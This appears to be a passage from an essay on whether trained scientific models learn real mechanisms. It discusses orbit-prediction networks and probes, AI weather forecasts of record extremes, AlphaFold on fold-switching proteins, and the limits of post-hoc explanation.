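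Fine-tuning may also destroy what researchers are trying to detect. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports that the forces from a fine-tuned network had almost no correlation with the true forces for the inner planets. A probe that left the network's weights unchanged found a correlation above 0.85 for the same planets. Both results can be right, because information can be present in a network without guiding how it learns a new task. Vafa also limits the claim, explaining in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the study examined whether AI has so far moved from good forecasts to world models, not whether it could.

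### A hundred past positions or two

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and represented every bin by its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so those of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, the best straight-line fit from a bin's list to its location had an R² of only about 0.86. The network can hardly calculate distances from such poor representations of position, let alone a force that depends on distance.

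Liu and colleagues therefore used the coordinates themselves as inputs. Vafa's team had found that this worked less well, and Liu's team found a reason. Each output became an input to the next step, so small errors grew until the simulated planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more stable.

After both changes the network forecast orbits well, but it represented the ellipse more accurately than the force. Liu and colleagues then restricted it to the last two positions, because Newton's law needs no more. They tested for both accounts by checking how well they could recover each quantity from the network's internal numbers:

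| Quantity recovered | R² with 100 past positions | R² with 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

These differences are larger than they look, because an R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about 32% of the quantity's standard deviation, while 0.999 leaves about 3%.

The network that represented the ellipse better also made more accurate forecasts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, because an error in one position changes an ellipse fitted to a hundred points less than it changes a calculation from two. A researcher who chose the more accurate network would therefore have chosen the one that better represented Kepler's ellipse over the one that better represented Newton's force.

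Even the two-position network learned much less than Newton's law. Every simulated orbit used the same value of GM, so the data could show how the force depends on position but not how it depends on the Sun's mass.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would cope with situations unlike its training data and that one that fits ellipses would not. They did not test this. A related experiment gives some reason for caution. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, trained models on three bodies that attract one another, then made G negative so that the bodies should repel. One model calculated forces from a learned energy, and its trajectories stayed bounded over runs a hundred times longer than those in training. But when G became negative, its bodies still moved more as if they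 attracted one another. The models followed the reversed law only when the researchers had written the energy as

V = G · U(q)

where training determines only U, a function of the bodies' positions q. With G in front, changing its sign reverses every force automatically. A model can therefore calculate forces and still give wrong answers when a constant in the law changes.

### What a linear probe can show

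Liu and colleagues obtained their R² scores with linear probes. If h is the list of numbers that a network computes at some layer, a linear probe looks for fixed weights w and a constant b that make

w · h + b

as close as possible to a chosen quantity, such as one component of the force. A high score shows that this layer contains the quantity in a form that later layers could easily use. It does not show that they use it.

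The score for force may also be partly a by-product of accurate forecasting. Rearranging Newton's rule for short steps gives

acceleration ≈ (r_{t+1} − 2r_t + r_{t−1}) / (Δt)²

The force per unit of mass is therefore roughly a weighted sum of the next position and the last two. If a layer contains all three positions, a linear probe can recover the force from it, however the network computed the next position. A network with only two inputs is especially likely to have such a layer. To show that the network uses the force, researchers would have to change the encoded force partway through the computation and check that the forecast path bends as Newton's law requires.

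A similar problem arises with elliptical orbits. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that a smooth curve fitted to Mars's recorded positions would approximately encode the parameters of its orbit. But almost any accurate description of the orbit would contain those parameters in some form, even if it didn't use an ellipse.

Probe results also depend on how researchers describe what they are looking for. Vafa and colleagues note that, in Othello, probes that label pieces as black or white give different results from probes that label them by whose turn it is. Researchers must also think of a quantity before they can probe for it. *JEPA-Anything* (2026), for example, reports that frequencies inside a network trained on simulated orbits scaled with orbit size to the power −1.4991. Kepler's third law gives −1.5, so the network had captured that regularity very precisely.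 But the researchers already knew to compare frequency with orbit size, and the result does not show that the network contained a law of force.

Poor forecasts do not prove that a model has missed the mechanism, either. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) argues that a video model can learn a law of motion and still produce a wrong video because it started with objects at the wrong positions or speeds.

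### What the researchers supplied

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation itself, but they supplied much more physics in advance. For *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022), they took 30 years of positions for 31 bodies, namely the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, from a NASA system. They trained a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. A small neural network computes a force along each link, and the model then calculates the acceleration of body i as

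aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) · Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ, with Fᵢⱼ = −Fⱼᵢ

The researchers had thus built in Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass, and his third, that bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They had also assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. The network received only relative positions, so its outputs could not depend on where the solar system was in space. The researchers rotated the system at random during training to teach the network that orientation does not matter either. They used the logarithm of distance because distances varied enormously.

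The researchers did not give the network the force law, the gravitational constant or any masses except the Sun's, which they set to 1 as the unit. After training the network, they used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its forces, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and favouring short formulas. The search tested more than 100 million candidates, and Newton's law got the best score.

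The masses the network learned were wrong by about 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the small neural network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to about 1.6%. The formula also forecast the orbits better than the network they had extracted it from. The remaining errors in mass were largest for bodies that barely affect any others, as Newton's law implies, since a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration.

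NASA computes such tables by fitting gravitational theory to observations, so the data Lemos and colleagues used already depended on the gravitational law. The same caution applies to *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026), which recovered the inverse-square law from the computed orbits of 246 asteroids and confirmed it on 31 others.

Qin supplied a more general principle and did not try to recover a formula. Qin assumed that some function L of a planet's present and next positions governs its motion, and that the actual path makes the total of L along it stationary. This means that a very small change to any one position leaves the total almost unchanged. If ψᵢ is the planet's position at step i, the condition is

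∂L(ψᵢ₋₁, ψᵢ)/∂ψᵢ + ∂L(ψᵢ, ψᵢ₊₁)/∂ψᵢ = 0

Once training has found L, a computer can solve this equation for the next position. Qin represented L by a small neural network and trained it on simulated orbits of Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and the dwarf planet Ceres, all of which are ellipses. Qin then launched simulated bodies from the Earth's orbit at speeds up to about 50% greater than the Earth's. The model correctly forecast that the fastest would escape, and the paths it predicted closely matched those from Newton's laws. Small errors appeared beyond about seven times the Earth's distance from the Sun, farther out than any orbit in the training data.

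The escape paths are good candidates for real predictions by Roger White's definitions, because nobody had selected the model to produce them. The model's success is partly due to Qin's assumption of the principle of stationary action. This is the general form into which physicists later put Newton's mechanics, although Qin emphasises that the method uses neither Newton's laws of motion nor the law of gravitation. Qin's version of the principle also ensures that a planet's next position depends only on its last two, and that one function applies to every planet. The escape paths also began in a region that the training orbits had covered, so the model could combine what it had learned there in a new way. The model did not yield a formula, and it could not show how the force depends on the Sun's mass, because the data included only one Sun.

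Adding physics to a model does not always improve both its forecasts and its match to the true mechanism. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, repeated a version of Vafa's force test with networks that used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how a planet's state changes over time. The average agreement between the networks' force directions and the true ones rose only from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. In another comparison, building in a calculation based on the distance and relative motion between bodies cut the squared error of the forecasts by about two-thirds, but angular momentum, which should stay constant along an orbit, drifted more.

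### What follows for the three positions

The argument from reach assumes that nothing in a model's design or training favours functions that are right about unfamiliar situations. Qin's escape paths are evidence against that assumption, because a suitable design did favour such functions. Sceptics can reply that a physicist supplied the design. Liu and colleagues also drew on physics, choosing their seemingly more modest restriction to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. The sceptics have a stronger case about training alone. Vafa's network was trained to make accurate forecasts, and it learned nothing like a law of gravity.

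Vafa and colleagues' work partly supports Sullivan's position. They did not need to read their network's weights to find evidence that it lacked the mechanism, so researchers can sometimes test the link between a model and the world while the model remains opaque. But although they knew that every orbit came from Newton's laws and that the forecasts were excellent, they could not infer from either fact what the network had learned. This supports Räz and Beisbart's claim that scientists also need to understand the model.

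An instrumentalist who wants only the positions of familiar planets can reasonably prefer Liu's hundred-position network. But Newton's law also gives the force on a planet, the mass of Jupiter and the speed needed to escape from the Sun. Vafa's network needed new labels to output forces, and it still got them wrong. Even at forecasting, Lemos's formula did better than the network it was derived from.

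Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that scientists cannot rely on extracting explanations from a model after training, because research on interpretability is "about interpreting the model, not the world". If the model has not learned a mechanism, there is none to extract. They propose designing models around mechanisms that can be reused in many situations. The orbit experiments support the first point, but also show how hard the proposal would be to carry out in a field whose laws nobody knows. Researchers there would not know whether to give a network two past positions or a hundred, or whether to probe it for forces or for something nobody has yet named. They could try many designs, but the most accurate one on familiar cases might again be the wrong one. To choose between designs, they would need cases for which the possible mechanisms predict different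 outcomes. For example, an ellipse and a force law give different predictions for a body moving fast enough to escape.

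## How models fare when the world leaves the record

Outside well-understood subjects such as planetary orbits, researchers have to judge a model by how it performs in conditions missing from its training data. A fair test also tries a theory-based method in the same conditions. Researchers have run such tests on weather, proteins, materials and human choice, though not always with a theory-based method for comparison.

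### Cyclones stronger than any in the data

Physics-based weather forecasts start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and use equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate what happens next. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that the equations apply in the same way when the weather breaks a historical record. A trained model might behave differently once the weather goes beyond the records in its training data.

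Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, looked for such a boundary in FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global weather in six-hour steps. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record, and the researchers created some by deleting storms from the training data. They removed every moment in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 when the air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-point scale. For comparison, they trained another version after removing a random quarter that contained no such storms. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

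The comparison version forecast the growth of these storms fairly well. The version trained without strong tropical cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast weakening. It forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones about as well as the other versions did. Neither its usual scores nor the forecasts themselves indicated that it would predict Category 3 strength for a Category 5 storm.

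Other versions were trained on data with strong storms removed from only one ocean. Those trained without strong storms from the western Pacific still forecast that all the Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the versions trained on all the data. The network's inputs contain information about location, so it could have learned a separate rule for each ocean, but it evidently applied some of what it learned from storms in the Atlantic and elsewhere to the western Pacific.

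The training data contained no strong tropical cyclones but included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures. The network could not apply what it learned from those storms to strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and the relationship between wind and pressure differs between the two. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network can learn about a storm in one place from storms elsewhere only if the same processes drive them.

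They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, a tropical cyclone roughly satisfies

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where V is the speed of the wind around the centre, r the distance from the centre, g the acceleration due to gravity, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The left side is the inward push from differences in pressure, which balances the outward effects of the storm's turning and the Earth's. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance, and those of the version trained on every storm broke it about as badly as those of the version without strong ones. As with Vafa's orbits, good forecasts did not require the law. The better version had simply seen storms of similar strength.

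Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to fail in the same way. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that suggests otherwise, from StormGen, a model that generates the hourly rainfall of a whole storm over southeast Texas from its opening hours. The researchers withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of rain from its training, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017, and then gave it the start of each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. But the researchers had also instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to predict that one was coming, and it may still fail to do so.

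### The flood in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. About 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres across. The most in the AI models' training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, had forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, had the timing right but forecast only about 25 millimetres. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also forecast the storm quite accurately.

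The successful models might have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or they might have learned from equally heavy storms of the same kind elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call "translocation". The training data contained many such storms at similar latitudes. To find out which had happened, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data altered so that no storm of this kind outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The new forecast for Dubai was only slightly above 30 millimetres, although the winds and pressures were still right.

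This is good evidence that GraphCast relies on storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The altered data left out the heaviest rain, but they also led the network to learn a false rule, that rain from such storms never exceeds 30 millimetres. Even an expert would come to accept a limit that held in almost every example. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because removing strong storms does not misrepresent the weaker ones.

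GraphCast also underestimates extreme rain when the amounts are within the range of its training data. For five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each produced more than 90 millimetres in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts gave between 30 and 60 millimetres, although its training data included a storm of the same kind with 126 millimetres. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to blurring. Networks learn large patterns more easily than small ones, and a forecast that puts a narrow band of rain slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, for the rain it missed and for the rain it wrongly predicted. Training therefore rewards smooth forecasts with low peaks. When a forecast falls short of a record, the cause may be blurring rather than an inability to go beyond the data.

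### Records and how to score them

In April 2026, physics-based models appeared to have a clear advantage in forecasting extreme weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which temperature or wind broke the local record for that month since 1979, including 162,751 cases of record heat in 2020 alone. The AI models GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better overall than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, but HRES had smaller errors on the records. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

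Two papers from October 2026 dispute this. All the AI models in the comparison return a single forecast. GraphCast's training makes the average squared error of that forecast as small as possible, and when the future is uncertain, the number that achieves this is the mean of the possible outcomes. FuXi and the third model, Pangu-Weather, were trained on the absolute error instead, which favours the median, but for a bell curve the median and the mean are the same. Such a forecast nearly always falls short on days that turn out to be extreme. Suppose the possible temperatures tomorrow follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On days when the temperature exceeds some threshold r, a perfect forecast of the mean is too low by an average of

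σ · φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (r − μ)/σ

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the probability below a. If μ is 38 °C and σ is 2 °C, the perfect forecast is on average about 3.1 degrees too low on days above 40 °C and about 4.7 degrees too low on days above 42 °C. We should therefore expect a mean forecast's shortfall to grow with the size of the record, whether or not the model can extrapolate.

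HRES is a single possible course of the weather rather than a mean, so it can reach an extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared it with the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts that represent the uncertainty. HRES was above that mean in more than 80% of record cases, so averaging weakens the extremes in physics-based forecasts too. Zhang and colleagues had also selected cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, to guard against one effect of picking out extreme days, and HRES still did better. But that check does not remove the difference between a mean and a single run.

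A fairer comparison uses probabilities. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, and the share of an ensemble's members that exceed a record serves as the probability p of breaking it. The Brier score over N cases is

(1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where oᵢ is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the score counts false alarms as well as misses. Wessel and colleagues applied it to forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the score of Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 was 24% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and the score of GenCast, another AI model, was 21% lower. Depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2 the figure was 9% to 17%. A simple statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble's misses down to a similar level, but the corrected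 forecasts then gave records too much probability.

These scores depend on which account of the past weather is treated as correct. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat for 2022, and ECMWF's operational estimate contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The AI models lead clearly when scored against the operational estimate, on which their developers had trained them further. The lead mostly disappears when they are scored against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble does better for some forecasts. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a better test because the developers did not train either model directly on them. Against those measurements, the AI models' Brier scores for records were 7% to 19% lower than the physics-based ensemble's.

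Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on extremes at and beyond the old record, using ERA5 as the truth. Three of the four were trained only on ERA5. The score covers both the probability and the severity of an extreme. In two-day forecasts of heat, the AI models did 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at a threshold two standard deviations beyond it. The standard deviation here measures how much each place's monthly maximum varies from year to year. Most of the larger advantage at the higher threshold came from days when no such heat occurred, because the physics-based ensemble forecast heat that extreme about eight times too often and the AI models raised fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases when heat that extreme did occur, three of the four AI models scored worse than the physics-based ensemble. For extreme cold,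 all four did better on the events that occurred. For wind the results were mixed, and one small model did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

The newer results therefore remove the evidence that AI models in general fail at record heat, but, as Wessel and colleagues accept, they do not show that the models can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the training data for a global model include Madrid's temperatures.

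Later work on cyclones shows that some weaknesses can be fixed quickly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but forecast peak winds that were too weak. FGN had learned from ERA5, in which cyclones are also too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training data also included nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. It forecast wind speeds better than a specialised physics-based model from the US weather agency. Five days ahead, its average error in a storm's position was 230 kilometres, against 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. This suggests that the earlier weakness in wind speed came largely from the data. It does not overturn the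 deletion experiment, because nobody withheld strong storms from this model.

### A warmer ocean

Record-breaking weather still occurs within today's climate. To test AI climate models on a different climate, *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of such models, raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2 and then by 4 kelvin. Theory and physics-based models both predict that the air over the ocean should warm by about as much as the water, and that the land should warm more.

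The AI models had done similarly well on many measures of the recent climate, but now they disagreed widely. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned parts, came fairly close to the physics-based model, and so did DLESyM, which uses only neural networks. In two others, the land warmed no more than the sea. In three, the ocean warmed too little and the land cooled, which is implausible.

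DLESyM's success suggests that a network may not need built-in equations to get this right, but the way its designers handle land may have helped. They fill in values over land from the temperature of the nearby sea, so those values rose with the ocean in the experiment, whereas they stayed fixed in several weaker models. *AIMIP Phase 1* concludes that this difference does not fully explain the results. There are no observations of such a world, so the physics-based model served as the standard of comparison, and the experiment could not show whether any network was more accurate than it.

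### Proteins with two shapes

Most proteins have one main folded shape, but fold-switching proteins have two, and many switch between them in response to signals in the cell. They are a hard test for AlphaFold, which was trained on proteins each paired with a single structure. It typically predicts one of the two shapes accurately and with high confidence but misses the other.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated more than 280,000 structures with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. Even for fold-switching proteins that were probably in the training data, the success rate was only 35%. They concluded that some of the successes came from memorised structures rather than from anything AlphaFold had learned about the energies of proteins. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s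 training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, checked this with CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network trained on fewer structures. They tested it on eight proteins whose second shapes AlphaFold 2 had found, and concluded that those successes came from AlphaFold 2's training set. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a later review that covers AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, reports that such models still often have difficulty predicting second shapes.

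The best evidence on the other side comes from James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov, who argued in 2022 that AlphaFold had learned an approximate version of the function that assigns an energy to each shape a protein can take. Proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. They withheld the sequences of related proteins that AlphaFold normally receives and instead gave it one sequence and a candidate structure. AlphaFold's confidence was a very good guide to which candidates were close to the true structure. On their account, the related sequences mainly give AlphaFold a starting point for its search, and it then uses the learned energy function to find the structure.

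*Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* rejects this account for fold-switching proteins and proposes that AlphaFold relies on sophisticated pattern recognition instead. The two sets of results are compatible, though, because telling a well-folded protein from a badly folded one is much easier than comparing two shapes that a protein really takes. AlphaFold could have learned an energy function good enough for the first task but not the second.

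Researchers have also tested models by changing the chemistry. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug that binds to it. On one standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position 80.5% of the time, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, which also mentions concerns that such benchmarks overlap with the training data. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, researchers altered the binding site or the ligand so that the two should no longer fit, for example by making their electric charges unfavourable or filling the site. The models sometimes shifted the ligand partway out but tended to leave it where it had been.

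No physics-based program was given the same test, but a chemist could have said which way the answer should change. A model that had learned what makes the ligand bind should have changed its prediction when those causes were removed. The models seem to have learned instead that this kind of protein binds this kind of ligand in this place, which is nearly always true of proteins in nature.

The structures can still be useful for finding drugs despite this failure. Researchers can take a structure from AlphaFold 2 and search for molecules that would bind to it, using separate software that scores each candidate by human-written rules inspired by physics. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes earlier studies in which such searches found new ligands similar in number and quality to those found with experimental structures.

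### Materials that are less new than they look

Materials scientists often test a model by leaving a class of materials out of its training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the energies of materials after removing every material that contained a certain element. In other tests they left out a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal structure. In many of these tests, the left-out materials lay in regions that the remaining data covered well, so the tests required less extrapolation than they appeared to, although researchers commonly call such tests out-of-distribution.

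If every bromine compound is removed from a model's training data, the data still contain compounds of chlorine and iodine, bromine's neighbours in the same column of the periodic table, and bromine behaves much as one would expect from them. Mendeleev used the same kind of reasoning to describe elements that nobody had found. A model that correctly predicts bromine's behaviour has made a useful inference, but much of its success may come from the periodic table, especially if its inputs describe each element by its position there.

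Whether a case is new depends on how it relates to the training data, not on why the researcher left it out. The rain in Dubai was likewise unprecedented locally but not globally. Theory also plays a different role in this field, because the energies in materials databases usually come from quantum-mechanical calculations. The models are fast substitutes for those calculations, much like the cosmologists' networks, so theory supplies the correct answers instead of competing with the models to find them.

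### Choices in a new setting

Theories of human choice are much rougher than those of physics, so their success is more surprising. Economists often ask people for the "certainty equivalent" of a gamble, the smallest sure sum they would accept in its place. Someone who would give up a 50% chance of $100 for $40, but not for less, has a certainty equivalent of $40. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared how well economic models and black-box algorithms predict these sums when the models and algorithms are moved to a new domain, such as different people or a different class of gambles.

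Their measure is the transfer error. Fit a model on data from one or more domains, call the result f, and apply it without refitting to a domain it has not seen. If that domain has n answers, and xᵢ is a gamble and yᵢ the sum that someone named for it, the transfer error can be the average squared miss:

(1/n) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

An ordinary held-out test uses other answers from the same domain, so it cannot show whether a model has learned about people in general or only about one group of students and one set of gambles.

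Andrews and colleagues also worked out a range that will contain the next transfer error with a chosen probability. Suppose, for example, that someone has tried a fitted model on 99 new domains and will now try it on one more. If all 100 are random draws from the same source, each is equally likely to be the hardest, so the chance that the last one produces the largest error is at most 1%. The guarantee depends on the new domain coming from the same source as the old ones, and ordinary held-out testing relies on the same assumption about individual cases. The guarantee does not hold if the next domain is of a kind never sampled before.

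Within a domain the black-box algorithms forecast better, but across domains the economic models did. A simple example suggests why. In one version of expected utility theory, the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning z dollars is

z · p^(1/a)

where a describes the person's attitude to risk. The answer of $40 above gives a value for a of about 0.76, and the formula then implies a certainty equivalent of about $120 for a 20% chance of $1,000. A random forest returns averages of the answers in its training data. If it has seen only gambles for up to $100, it can never return $120, whatever the question.

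The formula might still be wrong about $1,000, since people may become more cautious as the sums grow. The black-box algorithms also predicted better within the domain they were trained on, which means that the economic models miss some real regularities in how people choose. Many of those regularities apparently do not hold in other domains. The comparison is now several years old, and it does not show how well a model first trained on much broader data, as TimesFM was for time series, would transfer to a new domain.

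### How unfamiliar the tests were

The table groups the tests by whether they involve new cases of a familiar kind, ranges that the training examples did not cover, or kinds of phenomena that a model's inputs and outputs do not describe.

| Test | Grade | Trained models | Theory-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai's rain in 2024 | New case, since similar storms had occurred elsewhere | Two of three forecast it well | Forecast it well |
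| Record heat in 2022 | Probably new cases for the most part | Better probabilities in most comparisons, though the size of the lead depends on the reference data | Missed more records |
| Category 5 cyclones, with strong storms withheld from one ocean | New case | Partly succeeded | Not tested |
| Category 5 cyclones, with strong tropical storms withheld everywhere | New range | Failed | Not tested |
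| Oceans 2 to 4 kelvin warmer | New range | Some plausible, others not | Served as the standard |
| Altered binding sites | New range | Mostly failed to respond | Chemistry gives the direction of the change |
| Materials with one element left out | Often a new case | Often within familiar territory | Supplied the answers |
| Gambles in a new domain | New case or new range | Worse than the economic models | Better, though worse at home |

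None of these tests clearly involves a new kind, though fold switching comes closest. AlphaFold can return either shape of a protein, so the second shape is at most a new range. But its output cannot represent the change from one shape to the other, or the signal that triggers it. The ESM-2 test also belongs among the new cases, since most new entries in a protein database are related to old ones.

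The strong version of the argument from reach, that black-box models fail far from their data, fits the results for the cyclone deletions and the altered binding sites, but not for the two climate models that simulated land warming correctly. The weaker version, that nobody can know beforehand where they will fail, has more support. All the climate models had reproduced the recent past reasonably well, and FourCastNet's ordinary scores did not change when researchers removed strong storms from its training data. AI ensembles partly address this problem by attaching probabilities to their forecasts, and Wessel and colleagues found those probabilities reliable for record heat. That test used past weather, however, and researchers would have to check the probabilities again for weather unlike any on Earth so far.

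Having the right theory did not guarantee the best forecast either. ECMWF's ensemble uses well-established laws of motion, but it missed many records because its member forecasts are too similar and because some processes near the ground, especially at night, are hard to calculate. Economic theory has no laws as well established, yet it transferred to new conditions better than the algorithms did. So how well a theory-based method does there depends on how much of the theory people can apply, as well as on whether the theory is true.

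## Whether scientists can learn what a model has learned

If scientists knew what a model had learned from its data, they could better judge where it will fail, and they might learn something about the phenomenon. The usual way to find out is post-hoc explanation, in which researchers train a model and then use a second procedure to describe its behavior. Examples include saliency maps and Breiman's test of shuffling one measurement at a time. Many researchers hope that a good description of an accurate model will also describe the world.

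### Why two good checks leave a gap

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this hope is mistaken. They set out the steps from the world to the explanation as a chain:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the true relationship between inputs and outcomes in the phenomenon, h is the trained model, which approximates f, and g is the explanation, which approximates h. Researchers can check both approximations. A model is reliable if its outputs match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. But scientists want to know how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, which Oh and Jin call its structure. Neither check tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon does, because the first compares only outputs with outcomes and the second compares the explanation only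 with the model.

One of their examples comes from Alex DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The maps were faithful, since swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps highlighted markers and cloudy areas of the lungs in the same way, so people had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to tell which of these belonged to the disease.

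Testing at new hospitals revealed that mistake, but it cannot reveal a mistake based on a pattern present in every hospital. Suppose radiographers everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease will then give the same outputs for every available patient, however many there are. Researchers could distinguish the two networks with an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. To get one, they would have to alter an image or find a ward where radiographers position everyone alike, and both require knowledge that does not come from the model.

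Oh and Jin argue that the gap would remain even if a model were right about every possible input. A simple case shows why. Suppose a builder lays 1 tile on the first day, 3 on the second, 5 on the third and so on. The total after n days is

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

One model adds up the first n odd numbers, and another squares n. Both always give the right total, and researchers could accurately describe how either one works, but only the first works as the builder does. A scientist who has the first model and believes that it works as the builder does is right by luck, because the second model would have passed the same checks.

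Researchers would learn more only about the network from a more detailed explanation, even one that traced every circuit. They can design a model to share some of the phenomenon's structure, but then they have supplied that structure themselves, as in Beisbart's "explanation in, explanation out". The model may still work differently from the phenomenon where the design leaves the details open.

The argument is more convincing about mechanisms than about causes. Oh and Jin count what would happen under different conditions as part of a phenomenon's structure. If a model were right about every input, including the results of experiments that change one input and hold the others fixed, scientists could use it to learn which inputs make a difference and by how much. They would be missing only an explanation of how those inputs make a difference. But nobody has a model known to be that reliable,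 so in practice scientists face the gap for causes too.

### What the defenders claim

Two years earlier, Nick Oh had defended these methods in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024). Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. An exact account of a complicated network would be as hard to follow as the network itself, and a simpler one must be partly false. Oh replies, much as Baumberger might, that partly false simplifications can still help people understand, but only if people know where the simplifications depart from the truth.

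Physicists know this about the ideal gas, but researchers often do not know it about explanations of networks. Oh acknowledges a proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a network's behaviour. Methods designed for a particular question did better, so Oh defends only methods that researchers have chosen for a specific task and tested.

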